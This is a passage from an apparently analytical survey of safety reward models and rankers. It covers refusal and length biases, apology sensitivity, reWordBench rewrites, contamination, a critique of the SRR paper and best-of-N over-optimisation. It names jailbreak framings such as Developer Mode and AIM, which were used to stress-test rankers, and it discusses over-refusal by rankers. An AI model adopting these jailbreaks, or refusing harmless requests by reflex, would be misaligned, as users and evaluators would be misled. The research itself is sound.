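The swap adds about 5 points to the score of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which prefers refusals for most harmless requests, and subtracts nearly 4 from that of UltraRM, which leans towards complying with everything. With equal weights, a ranker that always refuses and one that always complies both score 50%, and ArmoRM's 4-point lead over Starling almost disappears.

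The always-refuse ranker does far better on the Safety part of RewardBench 2, where declining is right in every item. If it picks the least compliant of the four responses each time, it should score about 100%, while the best real ranker in Malik and colleagues' results scores 96.9%. A cruder program that searches for "I'm sorry" would do worse, because the marking rules sometimes call for a partial refusal.

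On RM-Bench's Safety part, the always-refuse ranker gets 64% if every prompt counts equally and 50% if harmful and harmless prompts get equal weight.

A test with only harmful prompts can't distinguish a ranker that identifies dangerous requests from one that scores refusals higher whatever the prompt. The second kind would pick refusals in best-of-N even when someone asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. A test therefore also needs harmless prompts, and these should look alarming. If they were all about cooking or tax, a ranker could pass by preferring a refusal whenever the prompt contained a word like "kill" or "bomb". Reporting accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts is better still, because a single average can hide a result like Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's 41.6%.

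### Long answers and neat formatting

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gives a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Making one technical term wrong lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47, and lengthening the wrong sentence raises it to 4.66.

RM-Bench uses three response styles (short, long, and long with formatting) to measure whether a ranker scores well for the wrong reason. A ranker that always preferred the longer response would average about 50%. For each prompt, it would get the three "easy" comparisons right, where the right response is longer, and the three "hard" ones wrong, where the wrong response is longer. It would also get roughly half of the other three right, where both responses have the same style. Length isn't perfectly balanced within each style, though. In the Safety part, the wrong responses are longer on average in all three,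 at 29, 183 and 438 tokens, compared with 25, 172 and 385 for the right ones.

Style affects rankers' accuracy less on safety than on other subjects. In the Chat part, where the wrong response contains a planted factual error, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 94.7% on easy comparisons to 33.9% on hard ones. Its Safety accuracy, calculated from the published averages, falls only from about 98% to 93%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues also found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the Safety part, presumably because a refusal and harmful instructions have so little in common.

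The Safety average hides a weakness on harmless prompts, though. These are the accuracies on the 157 prompts that deserve an answer:

| Ranker | Style favours the answer | Same style | Style favours the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 97.5 | 90.2 | 79.4 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 80.9 | 65.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 96.8 | 92.8 | 57.5 |
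| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 97.0 | 88.8 | 48.0 |

The last column is the hardest because a bias toward length and a bias toward refusals both lead to the wrong choice. With harmful prompts, the hard comparisons pair a short refusal with a long harmful answer, so a bias toward refusals helps. On prompts that deserve an answer, FsfairX ranks the answer above the refusal in 93% of cases when the styles match, but in only 58% when the refusal is longer or better formatted. It evidently distinguishes these prompts from harmful ones to some extent, but style often outweighs that distinction.

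Some of this bias seems to come from the preference data. Liu and colleagues tested reward models trained from the same base model, Tülu 2 13B, on different preference data. Across all subjects, the model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, got 87.0% of easy comparisons right and 15.5% of hard ones. The model trained on HH-RLHF got 69.2% and 49.7% right. Style can also bias a ranker in the opposite direction. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a ranker, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

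Style-balanced pairs address the length problem well, but they don't prevent the refusal shortcut, because a response that refuses does so in all three styles.

### Apologies and the order of responses

Refusals often begin with an apology, so a ranker may learn to reward apologetic wording instead of the decision to refuse. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges, measuring how consistent each judge was, how well it agreed with people, and whether apologetic or wordy phrasing changed its verdict. In the worst case, apologetic phrasing alone could shift a judge's preferences by 98%, which is enough to decide which of two chatbots looks safer. Larger models weren't consistently less affected.

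Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which combine the verdicts of several models. Juries agreed better with people and were less sensitive to phrasing, but even the best one still showed the effect. This would be expected if the models share the bias, because voting only cancels errors that differ between them.

A more direct remedy is to vary the apology and the content independently. If the request is for a poison recipe, the four responses would be a refusal with an apology, a blunt refusal, a recipe that opens with "I'm so sorry you're going through this", and the recipe alone. Comparing the blunt refusal with the apologetic recipe exposes a ranker that relies on the apology, because it will rank the recipe higher, even though it would pass most ordinary tests.

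The order of the responses matters only for judges that read both at once. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't favor the first one, but a chat model shown both can. Putting the responses in random order doesn't expose this bias, because a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%, the same as guessing. The usual fix is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. A judge that always picks the first response then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

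### Rewriting the test

If a ranker relies on meaning, rewording a pair shouldn't change its choice. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrote RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some rewrites add quotation marks or a random Twitter handle, while others introduce typos, paraphrase the text with Llama 3 70B, or translate it into Spanish and back five times. The paper tested ten of the leading rankers as of December 2024, seven of them ordinary reward models. The rewrites changed the rankers' order as well as their scores. The reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

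Four rewrites concern safety in particular. They put the harmful prompt inside a popular jailbreak, a text meant to talk a chatbot out of refusing. One tells the chatbot to pretend that it is in "Developer Mode", and another to play AIM, an amoral character who never refuses. A third has it voice a fictional computer that obeys every order, and the fourth asks for a second answer from an unrestricted character called BH. These are the accuracies in percent:

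| Ranker | Original | Developer Mode | AIM | Fictional computer | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 91 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 82 | 97 | 90 | 78 | 75 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 87 | 88 | 32 | 47 | 86 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89 | 55 | 58 | 39 | 55 |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 91 | 67 | 8 | 12 | 61 |

The Self-taught Evaluator, a language model trained to compare responses, preferred the harmful answer in 92% of pairs when the AIM text was added to the prompt. With that text, the prompt explicitly asks for a harmful answer, so a ranker that mainly rewards following instructions will choose it. That would be a serious fault in a safety ranker, but a different one from misranking answers because of a typo.

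The high scores in this table are weak reassurance because Wu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks only to the 490 pairs in which a refusal is right. The always-refuse ranker would therefore get 100% in every column. QRM's rise from 82% to 97% may simply mean that the jailbreak made the prompt look more suspicious. A fairer test would also put harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks.

Paraphrasing is closer to what ordinary users do. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 and found that paraphrasing lowered its score by 11.8 points on Safety, compared with 5.0 on ordinary chat. Some of the larger drop may come from the paraphrases themselves. Llama 3, which wrote them, has safety training and may have softened harmful text, making the two responses more alike. Wu and colleagues checked by hand whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but only on a small scale.

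They also tried to make the reward model less sensitive to wording. For each response $y$ with rating $s$ they added a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and trained on the loss

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary regression, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With $\alpha = 10$ the model also became more robust to rewrites it had never trained on. Across all the rewrites, its Safety accuracy fell by 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%, while the ordinary model's fell by 9.2 points, from 84.6% to 75.3%. After the rewrites it was still less accurate than the ordinary model on Safety, but more accurate on the other three parts of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues suspect that Safety is the exception because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples.

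A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself, because a ranker that guesses at random has no drop. Later work on robust training, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also tests on reWordBench, and interpreting its results also requires the accuracy before and after the inputs are transformed.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

Accuracy changes only when a ranker reverses its choice. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for smaller changes in the ranker's confidence in the right response, defined as the Bradley–Terry probability $M = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$. If a typo in the prompt shrinks the score gap from 4 to 2, the ranker still chooses correctly, but its confidence falls from 98% to 88%.

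For each pair, the method subtracts the pair's confidence after the change, $M_i'$, from its confidence before, $M_i$. The effect size is the mean of these differences, $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$, divided by their standard deviation. If the change had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. To test whether chance could explain the result, the method therefore flips the sign of each difference at random and recalculates the test statistic, and it does this $B$ times. If $c$ of these runs give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

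Zang and colleagues applied ten changes to RM-Bench and tested 26 rankers. Five changes affect the prompt (quotation marks, odd spacing, a stray username, a stray link, and typos). The other five affect the responses (synonyms, added length, added Markdown, translation, and translation combined with formatting). Running so many tests produces false alarms, so the method includes a correction that limits their expected share among the significant results.

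In the Chat part, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 rankers. Synonyms did so for 20, and a meaningless username in the prompt did so for 12. The paper's text reports that 21 rankers fail on both kinds of change, but its table shows only 15.

Zang and colleagues split the Safety results into prompts that should be answered and prompts that should be refused. Significant losses of confidence are common in both groups, much as they are in Chat, but rare in mathematics and programming. FsfairX, for example, is very robust on programming but not on safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that rankers are robust on objective subjects but not on subjective ones.

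Part of that contrast has a simpler explanation. Even Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top ranker in Liu and colleagues' results, gets only 60.6% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 54.5% of its programming pairs right. A ranker that is nearly guessing starts with little confidence in the right response, so that confidence can't fall far. It can fall much further on Safety, where many rankers are about 90% accurate. Rankers may really be brittle on Safety, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't establish it.

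The effect size also doesn't show how large the drop is. A mean drop of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.5, and so does a mean drop of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40, though the larger drop would change a ranker's choice much more often. The method also treats only losses of confidence as a problem, so it doesn't flag the effect of −0.489 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in the Chat part, a large gain in confidence from adding Markdown alone. Anyone using the method should therefore also report how many pairs changed order and in which direction.

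### Test prompts in the training data

A ranker can also score well because its training data contains test prompts or near-copies of them, a problem called contamination. If the data includes an exact copy of a test pair, the ranker can memorise the label. A copied prompt with different responses reveals less about the label, but on safety tests the ranker may still learn from it that the request should be refused.

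The best-known case among reward models involves Skywork's 2024 preference data. Some prompts in the first version, which had about 82,000 pairs, overlapped with RewardBench. Skywork then released a second version without 4,957 pairs, all from a collection with prompts written by a Llama model. Overlap can therefore arise without anyone copying the test, since a language model may reproduce prompts it saw during training.

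The effect on the scores seems to have been small. Skywork retrained its rankers on the cleaned data, and their overall RewardBench scores went up slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one. If memorised prompts had been important, the scores should have fallen. Malik and colleagues tested both versions on RewardBench 2:

| Ranker | Overall, original data | Overall, cleaned data | Safety, original data | Safety, cleaned data |
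|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 71.7 | 93.3 | 94.2 |

These differences are small enough that retraining alone could produce them. Because each version has only one published model, an effect of about a point in either direction is still possible.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that memorisation has a small effect. If a ranker's true accuracy is $a$ and it has memorised a share $m$ of the test pairs, its score is $a + m(1-a)$. With 90% accuracy, memorising 5% of the pairs adds only half a point, because the ranker would have got most of them right anyway. It would have to memorise half the test to raise its score from 90% to 95%. A weaker ranker gains more: with 60% accuracy, the same 5% would add 2 points. Even half a point, though, can reorder the top of a leaderboard.

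The standard reply to contamination is to write new prompts. RewardBench 2 mostly uses new ones, but its Safety prompts were already public. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty benchmarks widely used to evaluate chatbots, which keeps the test separate from those benchmarks but doesn't show whether a ranker's training data contain the Safety prompts. Once new prompts are published, later rankers may also be trained on them, so developers need to search their training data for the test prompts or use a test that its makers keep private.

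## What does a close check of one published ranker show?

Safety Representation Ranking (SRR) is a small ranker that uses a chatbot's hidden states to pick the safest of several responses. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that SRR picks the safe response in 80 to 96% of test pairs after training on only 50 prompts. The paper suits a close check because it describes its labels openly and gives enough percentages for readers to work out most of its test sizes. The conference listing has the same abstract as the preprint, and there seems to be no later version with different figures.

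### How the ranker works

SRR leaves the chatbot unchanged. It runs the prompt and each response through the chatbot and takes the last token's hidden state from one layer, about a quarter of the way up. This hidden state can reflect the whole text because a chatbot processes text from left to right. A linear map then shortens each hidden state, which is typically a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The shortened vectors, one for the prompt and one for each of $m$ responses, go through a single transformer layer, which updates each vector using information from the others. If $o_x$ is the resulting vector for the prompt and $o_i$ the one for response $i$, the response's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

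$$s_i = \frac{o_x \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_x\rVert\,\lVert o_i\rVert}.$$

The layer mixes the vectors, so a response's score depends on the other responses in the list, unlike a score from an ordinary reward model.

For training, SRR turns the scores into probabilities and compares them with a target that divides all the probability equally among the $k$ safe responses:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\ \text{safe}} \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{1/k}{\hat p_i}.$$

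This is a listwise loss, meaning that it covers the whole list at once. In the experiments, however, every list had just one safe and one harmful response. The loss then reduces to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \hat p_{\text{safe}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{harmful}}}{\tau}\right),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $s/\tau$ as the score. The number $\tau$ matters because two cosines differ by at most 2. With $\tau = 1$ the ranker could never give the safe response a probability above $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, while with $\tau = 0.1$ there is practically no limit.

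### The reported accuracies

Du and colleagues built rankers on three chatbots with about seven billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rankers themselves have fewer than five million. The prompts came from HarmBench, SorryBench and JailbreakBench, three public collections of harmful requests. From each collection, 50 prompts served for training and the rest for testing. The only competitor was a reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. These are the accuracies in percent:

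| Tested on | Ranker | Qwen | Mistral | Vicuna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | SRR trained on HarmBench | 82.35 | 91.55 | 90.40 | 88.10 |
| HarmBench | SRR trained on SorryBench | 76.47 | 90.14 | 80.00 | 82.20 |
| HarmBench | SRR trained on JailbreakBench | 79.41 | 89.44 | 90.40 | 86.42 |
| HarmBench | GPT-2 reward model | 41.18 | 35.21 | 57.60 | 44.66 |
| SorryBench | SRR trained on SorryBench | 85.57 | 90.15 | 87.98 | 87.90 |
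| SorryBench | SRR trained on HarmBench | 76.96 | 88.06 | 66.04 | 77.02 |
| SorryBench | SRR trained on JailbreakBench | 72.41 | 87.16 | 78.59 | 79.39 |
| SorryBench | GPT-2 reward model | 56.72 | 52.82 | 55.26 | 54.93 |
| JailbreakBench | SRR trained on JailbreakBench | 80.00 | 95.65 | 95.24 | 90.30 |
| JailbreakBench | SRR trained on HarmBench | 80.00 | 93.48 | 85.71 | 86.40 |
| JailbreakBench | SRR trained on SorryBench | 77.78 | 89.13 | 76.19 | 81.03 |
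| JailbreakBench | GPT-2 reward model | 70.00 | 67.39 | 50.00 | 62.46 |

The paper's text misreports the results in its table. It gives 82.35%, 91.55% and 90.40% as Qwen's results on the three benchmarks, but these are the results of the three chatbots on HarmBench. Qwen's results are 82.35%, 85.57% and 80.00%, the lowest of the three chatbots on every benchmark. The text also concludes that the method can adapt to larger models, although all three chatbots are about the same size.

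### Recovering the test sizes

Du and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tested, but their reported percentages nearly determine that number. Accuracy is the number of correct pairs divided by the number tested, and when the test is small, few fractions round to a given percentage with two decimals.

The accuracies reported for Qwen on HarmBench could come from as few as 34 pairs, if all four rankers in that column were tested on the same pairs. The smallest test that can give 82.35% has 17 pairs, with 14 ranked correctly. GPT-2's 41.18% (7 of 17) and the 76.47% (13 of 17) also fit that size, but 79.41% would need 13.5 correct. With 34 pairs, all four figures fit, at 28, 14, 26 and 27 correct. The same search gives 142 pairs for Mistral (130 correct for the ranker trained on HarmBench) and 125 for Vicuna (113 correct). These are the smallest sizes that fit, and they are inferred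 rather than reported.

The fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. A test of $n$ pairs can produce a random two-decimal percentage with probability of about $n/10{,}000$, so 142 pairs would fit one random figure 1.4% of the time and four random figures almost never. The method doesn't work for tests with many thousands of pairs, because nearly every size in that range fits.

Multiples of a size fit as well as the size itself, but the number of prompts sets a limit. The part of HarmBench that Du and colleagues used has 200 prompts, which leaves 150 for testing. SorryBench originally had 450 prompts and JailbreakBench has 100 harmful ones, which leaves 400 and 50. If each prompt supplied at most one pair, these sizes fit SRR's results:

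| Benchmark | Prompts left for testing | Qwen | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 150 | 34, 68, 102 or 136 | 142 | 125 |
| SorryBench | 400 | 395 | 335 | 341 |
| JailbreakBench | 50 | 45 | 46 | 42 |

The sizes in each row are below that benchmark's limit, which confirms that the table of accuracies has the right headings and the text is wrong. But a few accuracies are impossible with the sizes given here: Vicuna's 66.04% with 341 pairs, GPT-2's 70.00% on JailbreakBench with 45 pairs, and all three of GPT-2's SorryBench results. Either these are misprints or Du and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a somewhat different set of pairs.

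Qwen scores 9 points below Mistral on HarmBench, but whether that gap is likely to be chance depends on whether Qwen was tested on 34 pairs or 136. With 34 pairs, Qwen's 95% Wilson interval is about 66–92%, compared with 86–95% for Mistral, so the gap may well be chance. With 136 pairs, Qwen's interval narrows to 75–88%, and two equally accurate rankers would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The larger size is more plausible. Qwen has pairs for 395 of 400 prompts on SorryBench and 45 of 50 on JailbreakBench, so it would be odd if it had pairs for only 34 of 150 on HarmBench.

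Even a real gap wouldn't show that Qwen's hidden states contain less information about safety. Each ranker judged responses written by its own chatbot, and the prompts left after filtering differed between chatbots, so Qwen's pairs may have been harder to rank.

In another experiment in the paper, SRR chose among a chatbot's own responses to harmful requests. On HarmBench it raised Qwen's share of safe responses from 82.52% to 83.22%, which fits an increase from 118 to 119 out of 143. On JailbreakBench the share rose much more, from 16.25% to 38.75%, or from 13 to 31 out of 80. But training left only 50 of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts unused, so the 80 must include training prompts or several attempts at the same prompt.

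### Labels made from keywords

To get both safe and harmful responses, Du and colleagues gave each chatbot every prompt 20 times after an example of refusing a harmful request and 20 times after an example of complying with one. They kept a response as safe only if it contained a word like "Sorry", "unable", "illegal" or "understand", and as harmful only if it contained "sure" or "certainly".

Such words are unreliable signs of safety. "I understand, here is how to pick the lock" would pass as safe, and so would a bomb recipe with a warning that bombs are illegal. The filter also discards instructive cases, such as a blunt "No" or a harmful answer that starts with step one.

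The filter makes the test almost trivially easy for a program that has the keywords. Such a program could add one point if a response contains any word from the safe list and subtract one if it contains any word from the harmful list. Every safe response would then score 0 or 1, and every harmful one −1 or 0. The program would never put a pair in the wrong order, and it would tie only when both responses contain words from both lists. With just six words, it would probably beat SRR on most of these tests, so an accuracy of 90% is no evidence for the "subtle safety signals" that the abstract mentions. Human preferences are a harder test, and the best ranker in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reached about 76% on the Safe RLHF pairs.

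Since every prompt is harmful, a ranker that always prefers refusals would also do very well. Du and colleagues did run one check on harmless prompts, in which SRR chose among ten answers from Qwen to competition mathematics problems. The share of correct answers stayed between 68.5% and 69.1%, compared with 68.7% without SRR. But chatbots hardly ever refuse to solve a mathematics problem, so this check would not have revealed a bias towards refusals. A harmless question that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, would have been a better test.

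SRR could also have detected the examples shown to the chatbot, instead of judging the response, if those examples were still in the input when Du and colleagues recorded the hidden states. Their description suggests that they fed in each response without the examples, which would avoid the problem.

### Does it transfer?

Du and colleagues conclude from the tests across benchmarks that SRR has learned general features of safety. But the responses in all three benchmarks were produced and labelled in the same way, so a ranker that had learned only to spot an apology would pass them too.

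A pure keyword detector would do better than SRR on these tests. It should lose almost no accuracy when the prompts change, because the keywords stay the same. SRR scores 2 to 11 points lower on average than a ranker trained on the benchmark being tested, and the Vicuna ranker's accuracy on SorryBench falls from 87.98% to 66.04% when it is trained on HarmBench instead. So SRR must have learned something less general than the keywords, perhaps features tied to the topics of its 50 training prompts. Transfer works best between HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which took some of its prompts from the same source as HarmBench.

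Two further tests went beyond harmful requests. On Harmcopy, SRR averaged 94.3%. The paper presents this as a test of privacy, although the set's name and the table's caption, which mentions "infringement", suggest copyright. The smallest test sets that could produce the reported accuracies are 52 pairs for Qwen, 24 for Mistral and 39 for Vicuna. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the accuracies were 54.8%, 52.1% and 50.6%. These are barely distinguishable from guessing, though Du and colleagues interpret them as a "foundational ability" to recognise fairer responses. BBQ's multiple-choice questions normally don't call for a refusal, so the result would make sense if SRR mainly recognises refusals.

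Part of the main result still holds. SRR's 27 accuracies on the three safety benchmarks are all above 50%, most of them far above, and chance can't explain them even at the smallest plausible test sizes. A tiny ranker trained on 50 prompts can usually distinguish a chatbot's refusals from its compliant responses using a single layer of the chatbot's hidden states.

### A baseline below chance

Comparison with the GPT-2 reward model makes SRR look better than it should. On Mistral's HarmBench pairs, the GPT-2 model ranked 50 of 142 correctly, or 35%, with a Wilson interval of 28 to 43%. This is below chance, so the model systematically scores the harmful responses higher, and reversing its scores would raise its accuracy to 65%. It may give higher scores to long or compliant answers, as the Peking University group's helpfulness model seems to.

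The paper calls the baseline "a pretrained GPT2" and doesn't make clear whether it was trained on the same pairs as SRR. It probably had little or no such training, since proper training on those pairs should have taught even GPT-2 to rank "Sorry" above "sure". A lead of up to 56 points over such a model is therefore weak evidence for the value of using hidden states. Better baselines would have been the keyword program, a current guard model, and a reward model trained from the same chatbot on the same pairs.

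Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language Ranker*, include that last comparison. Several of the same researchers applied nearly the same design to mathematics, programming and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). The ranker chose one of ten responses, and the figures show how often its choice was correct with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the chatbot:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Mathematics | Programming | Function calling |
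|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state ranker | 0.3 million | 46.3 | 54.5 | 32.6 |
| Reward model from the same chatbot | 176 million | 45.1 | 52.9 | 32.8 |
| Reward model from GPT-2 | 137 million | 42.9 | 47.7 | 29.4 |
| First response, no ranking | – | 25.1 | 41.9 | 10.6 |

The hidden-state ranker beats GPT-2 on all three tasks but roughly ties with the reward model from the same chatbot. With Qwen2.5 32B, the larger reward model wins two of the three tasks. If the same pattern holds for safety, a hidden-state ranker would give about the same quality with much less compute, but SRR would lose most of its lead if it were compared with a reward model from the same chatbot instead of GPT-2. The comparison may slightly favor the small ranker, because the reward model was harder to tune. The reward model's accuracy on mathematics varied from 41.2% to 45.1% across eight settings, while the small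 ranker's varied by only 0.6 points across twelve.

Zhang and colleagues also compared layers. On the mathematics problems, hidden states from about 60% of the way up gave 46.3%, compared with 44.6% at 30% and 41.2% at 10%. SRR used a layer at 25% and its paper reports no such comparison, so a higher layer might have worked better. *Language Ranker* also replaced the prompt's hidden state with a fixed learned vector and lost about 2 points. The same experiment with SRR would show whether it uses the prompt at all, since it can rank responses largely without the prompt when every prompt deserves a refusal.

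### Other rankers built on hidden states

Hidden states can also predict preference labels that don't come from keywords. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from a red-teaming dataset. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many directions, only a few of which are active in any text. The method picks the 128 directions most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones, then measures how far each response points along them.

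With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, SparseRM ordered 94.4% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 90.2% of the red-teaming pairs correctly. The choice of directions matters little, since random ones gave 93.0% and 88.0%. A network trained on the full hidden state scored 94.7% and 90.3%. The information needed to order the pairs is evidently spread widely through the layer, and a simple network can find it.

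The 94.4% still calls for some caution. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF reached only about 79%, and a random sample of that dataset should contain many close pairs. SparseRM's pairs were probably easier, perhaps because more of them paired a safe response with an unsafe one. The red-teaming data may also contain shortcuts. In the paper's sample pairs, both answers to a question about shoplifting are refusals, but the better one begins with an apology and has two sentences, while the worse one is a curt "You can't steal clothes." Either length or the apology would be enough to identify the better answer.

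*SparseRM* also reports that training the same network as a classifier, to label each response as good or bad instead of comparing the two, lowered its accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF from 94.4% to 85.7%. The hidden states and the pairs were the same, so the training objective accounts for the loss of nearly 9 points.

*LEGEND* uses a model's hidden states to improve the training data. It finds a direction in the hidden-state space that represents safety and measures how far apart two responses lie along it. This distance gives each preference pair a margin in addition to a preferred response.

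*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranker closest in purpose to SRR. The ranker uses every layer instead of one. At each layer, a linear classifier separates the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses, and a weighting step combines the classifiers' outputs into one score. The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, none of which had received safety training, and the labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

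Deng and colleagues publish no table of pairwise accuracies, so a direct comparison with SRR isn't possible. They instead report how often two guard models judged the output toxic, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. When the ranker picked the best of several responses, the rate fell from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for Llama 2 13B.

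The weak result for the 13B model is surprising because Deng and colleagues had found its safe and unsafe hidden states even more clearly separated than those of the 7B model. They had plotted these states along the two directions in which they vary most. Clear separation in such a plot evidently doesn't guarantee a useful ranker. One reason may be that the plots used responses from a dataset, while the ranker had to choose among responses the model had just written, which can be much more alike.

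Small design choices also affect the results. Deng and colleagues tried averaging the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last token's. Without ranking, Llama Guard 2 judged 35.2% of Llama 2 7B's responses to Salad-Bench prompts unsafe. Choosing responses with the last token's hidden state lowered this to 17.7%, but choosing with the average raised it to 43.4%.

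## Does a more accurate ranker make the system safer?

A more accurate ranker doesn't guarantee a safer chatbot. SRR ordered 82% of Qwen's HarmBench pairs correctly, but using it to choose among Qwen's responses raised the share of safe ones by less than a percentage point. The ranker in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* had the highest pairwise accuracy in that paper's tests but didn't always produce the safest chatbot. *Personalized RewardBench* uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a ranker's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chatbot it helps to train.

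The gap arises partly because accuracy weights every test pair equally, while best-of-N uses only the top-scoring response. A ranker can be right about nearly all responses and still be wrong about the few it scores highest. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not their scores are correct.

### How the more accurate ranker can choose worse

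Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's responses to a harmful request are safe, 9% are openly harmful, and 1% are harmful in disguise, such as a recipe for poison gas written as a warning about what not to mix. Ranker A scores every safe response above every openly harmful one, but it gives the disguised ones the highest scores. Ranker B places a fifth of the safe responses below all the harmful ones and the rest above them.

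If we draw one safe and one harmful response at random, A orders them correctly 90% of the time and B 80% of the time. In best-of-N, A picks a harmful response when there is a disguised one among the N, or when none of the N is safe. B does so only when it recognises none of the N as safe and at least one is harmful. The probabilities are

$$\text{A: } 1 - 0.99^N + 0.09^N, \qquad \text{B: } 0.28^N - 0.18^N,$$

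where 0.28 is the share of responses that B doesn't recognise as safe and 0.18 is the share that are safe but that B scores too low.

| Responses sampled (N) | Harmful choices with A (90% accuracy) | Harmful choices with B (80% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 14.9% | almost none |
| 100 | 63.4% | almost none |

A is the better choice when there are two responses to rank, as we would expect from its higher accuracy, but with 16 it makes the chatbot more dangerous than having no ranker. B makes more mistakes, but they do little damage because B only has to recognise one safe response out of the 16.

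A's results improve and then worsen as N grows. This is the usual sign of over-optimisation, which means pushing for a high score so hard that true quality falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common in best-of-N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower true quality in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

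### Harmful choices in best-of-256

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, looked for this effect in real harmful outputs. They took 714 harmful prompts from public collections and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered out responses that scored below 0.95 for safety, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. A separate classifier, from HarmBench, then judged whether the chosen response was harmful.

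The result depended on the reward model. With a helpfulness model from the Peking University group, the share of harmful choices rose from 9.1% with one response to choose from to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter and the harm labels were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference. At 256 responses, the gap between the two reward models is about four standard errors, even if their choices are treated as separate samples.

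The team also separated two ways a harmful response could win. At 256 responses, cases where no safe response had passed the filter accounted for 1.6 points with either reward model. Cases where a harmful response outscored every safe one accounted for 11.7 points with the Peking University model and 5.3 with Skywork's. Sampling more responses made the first kind of case rarer, so the rise with the Peking University model came from bad ranking.

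Wachi and colleagues prove that a small average error is no protection. Let $p$ be the chance that a random response is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe response the chatbot could give. The chance of an unsafe choice is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

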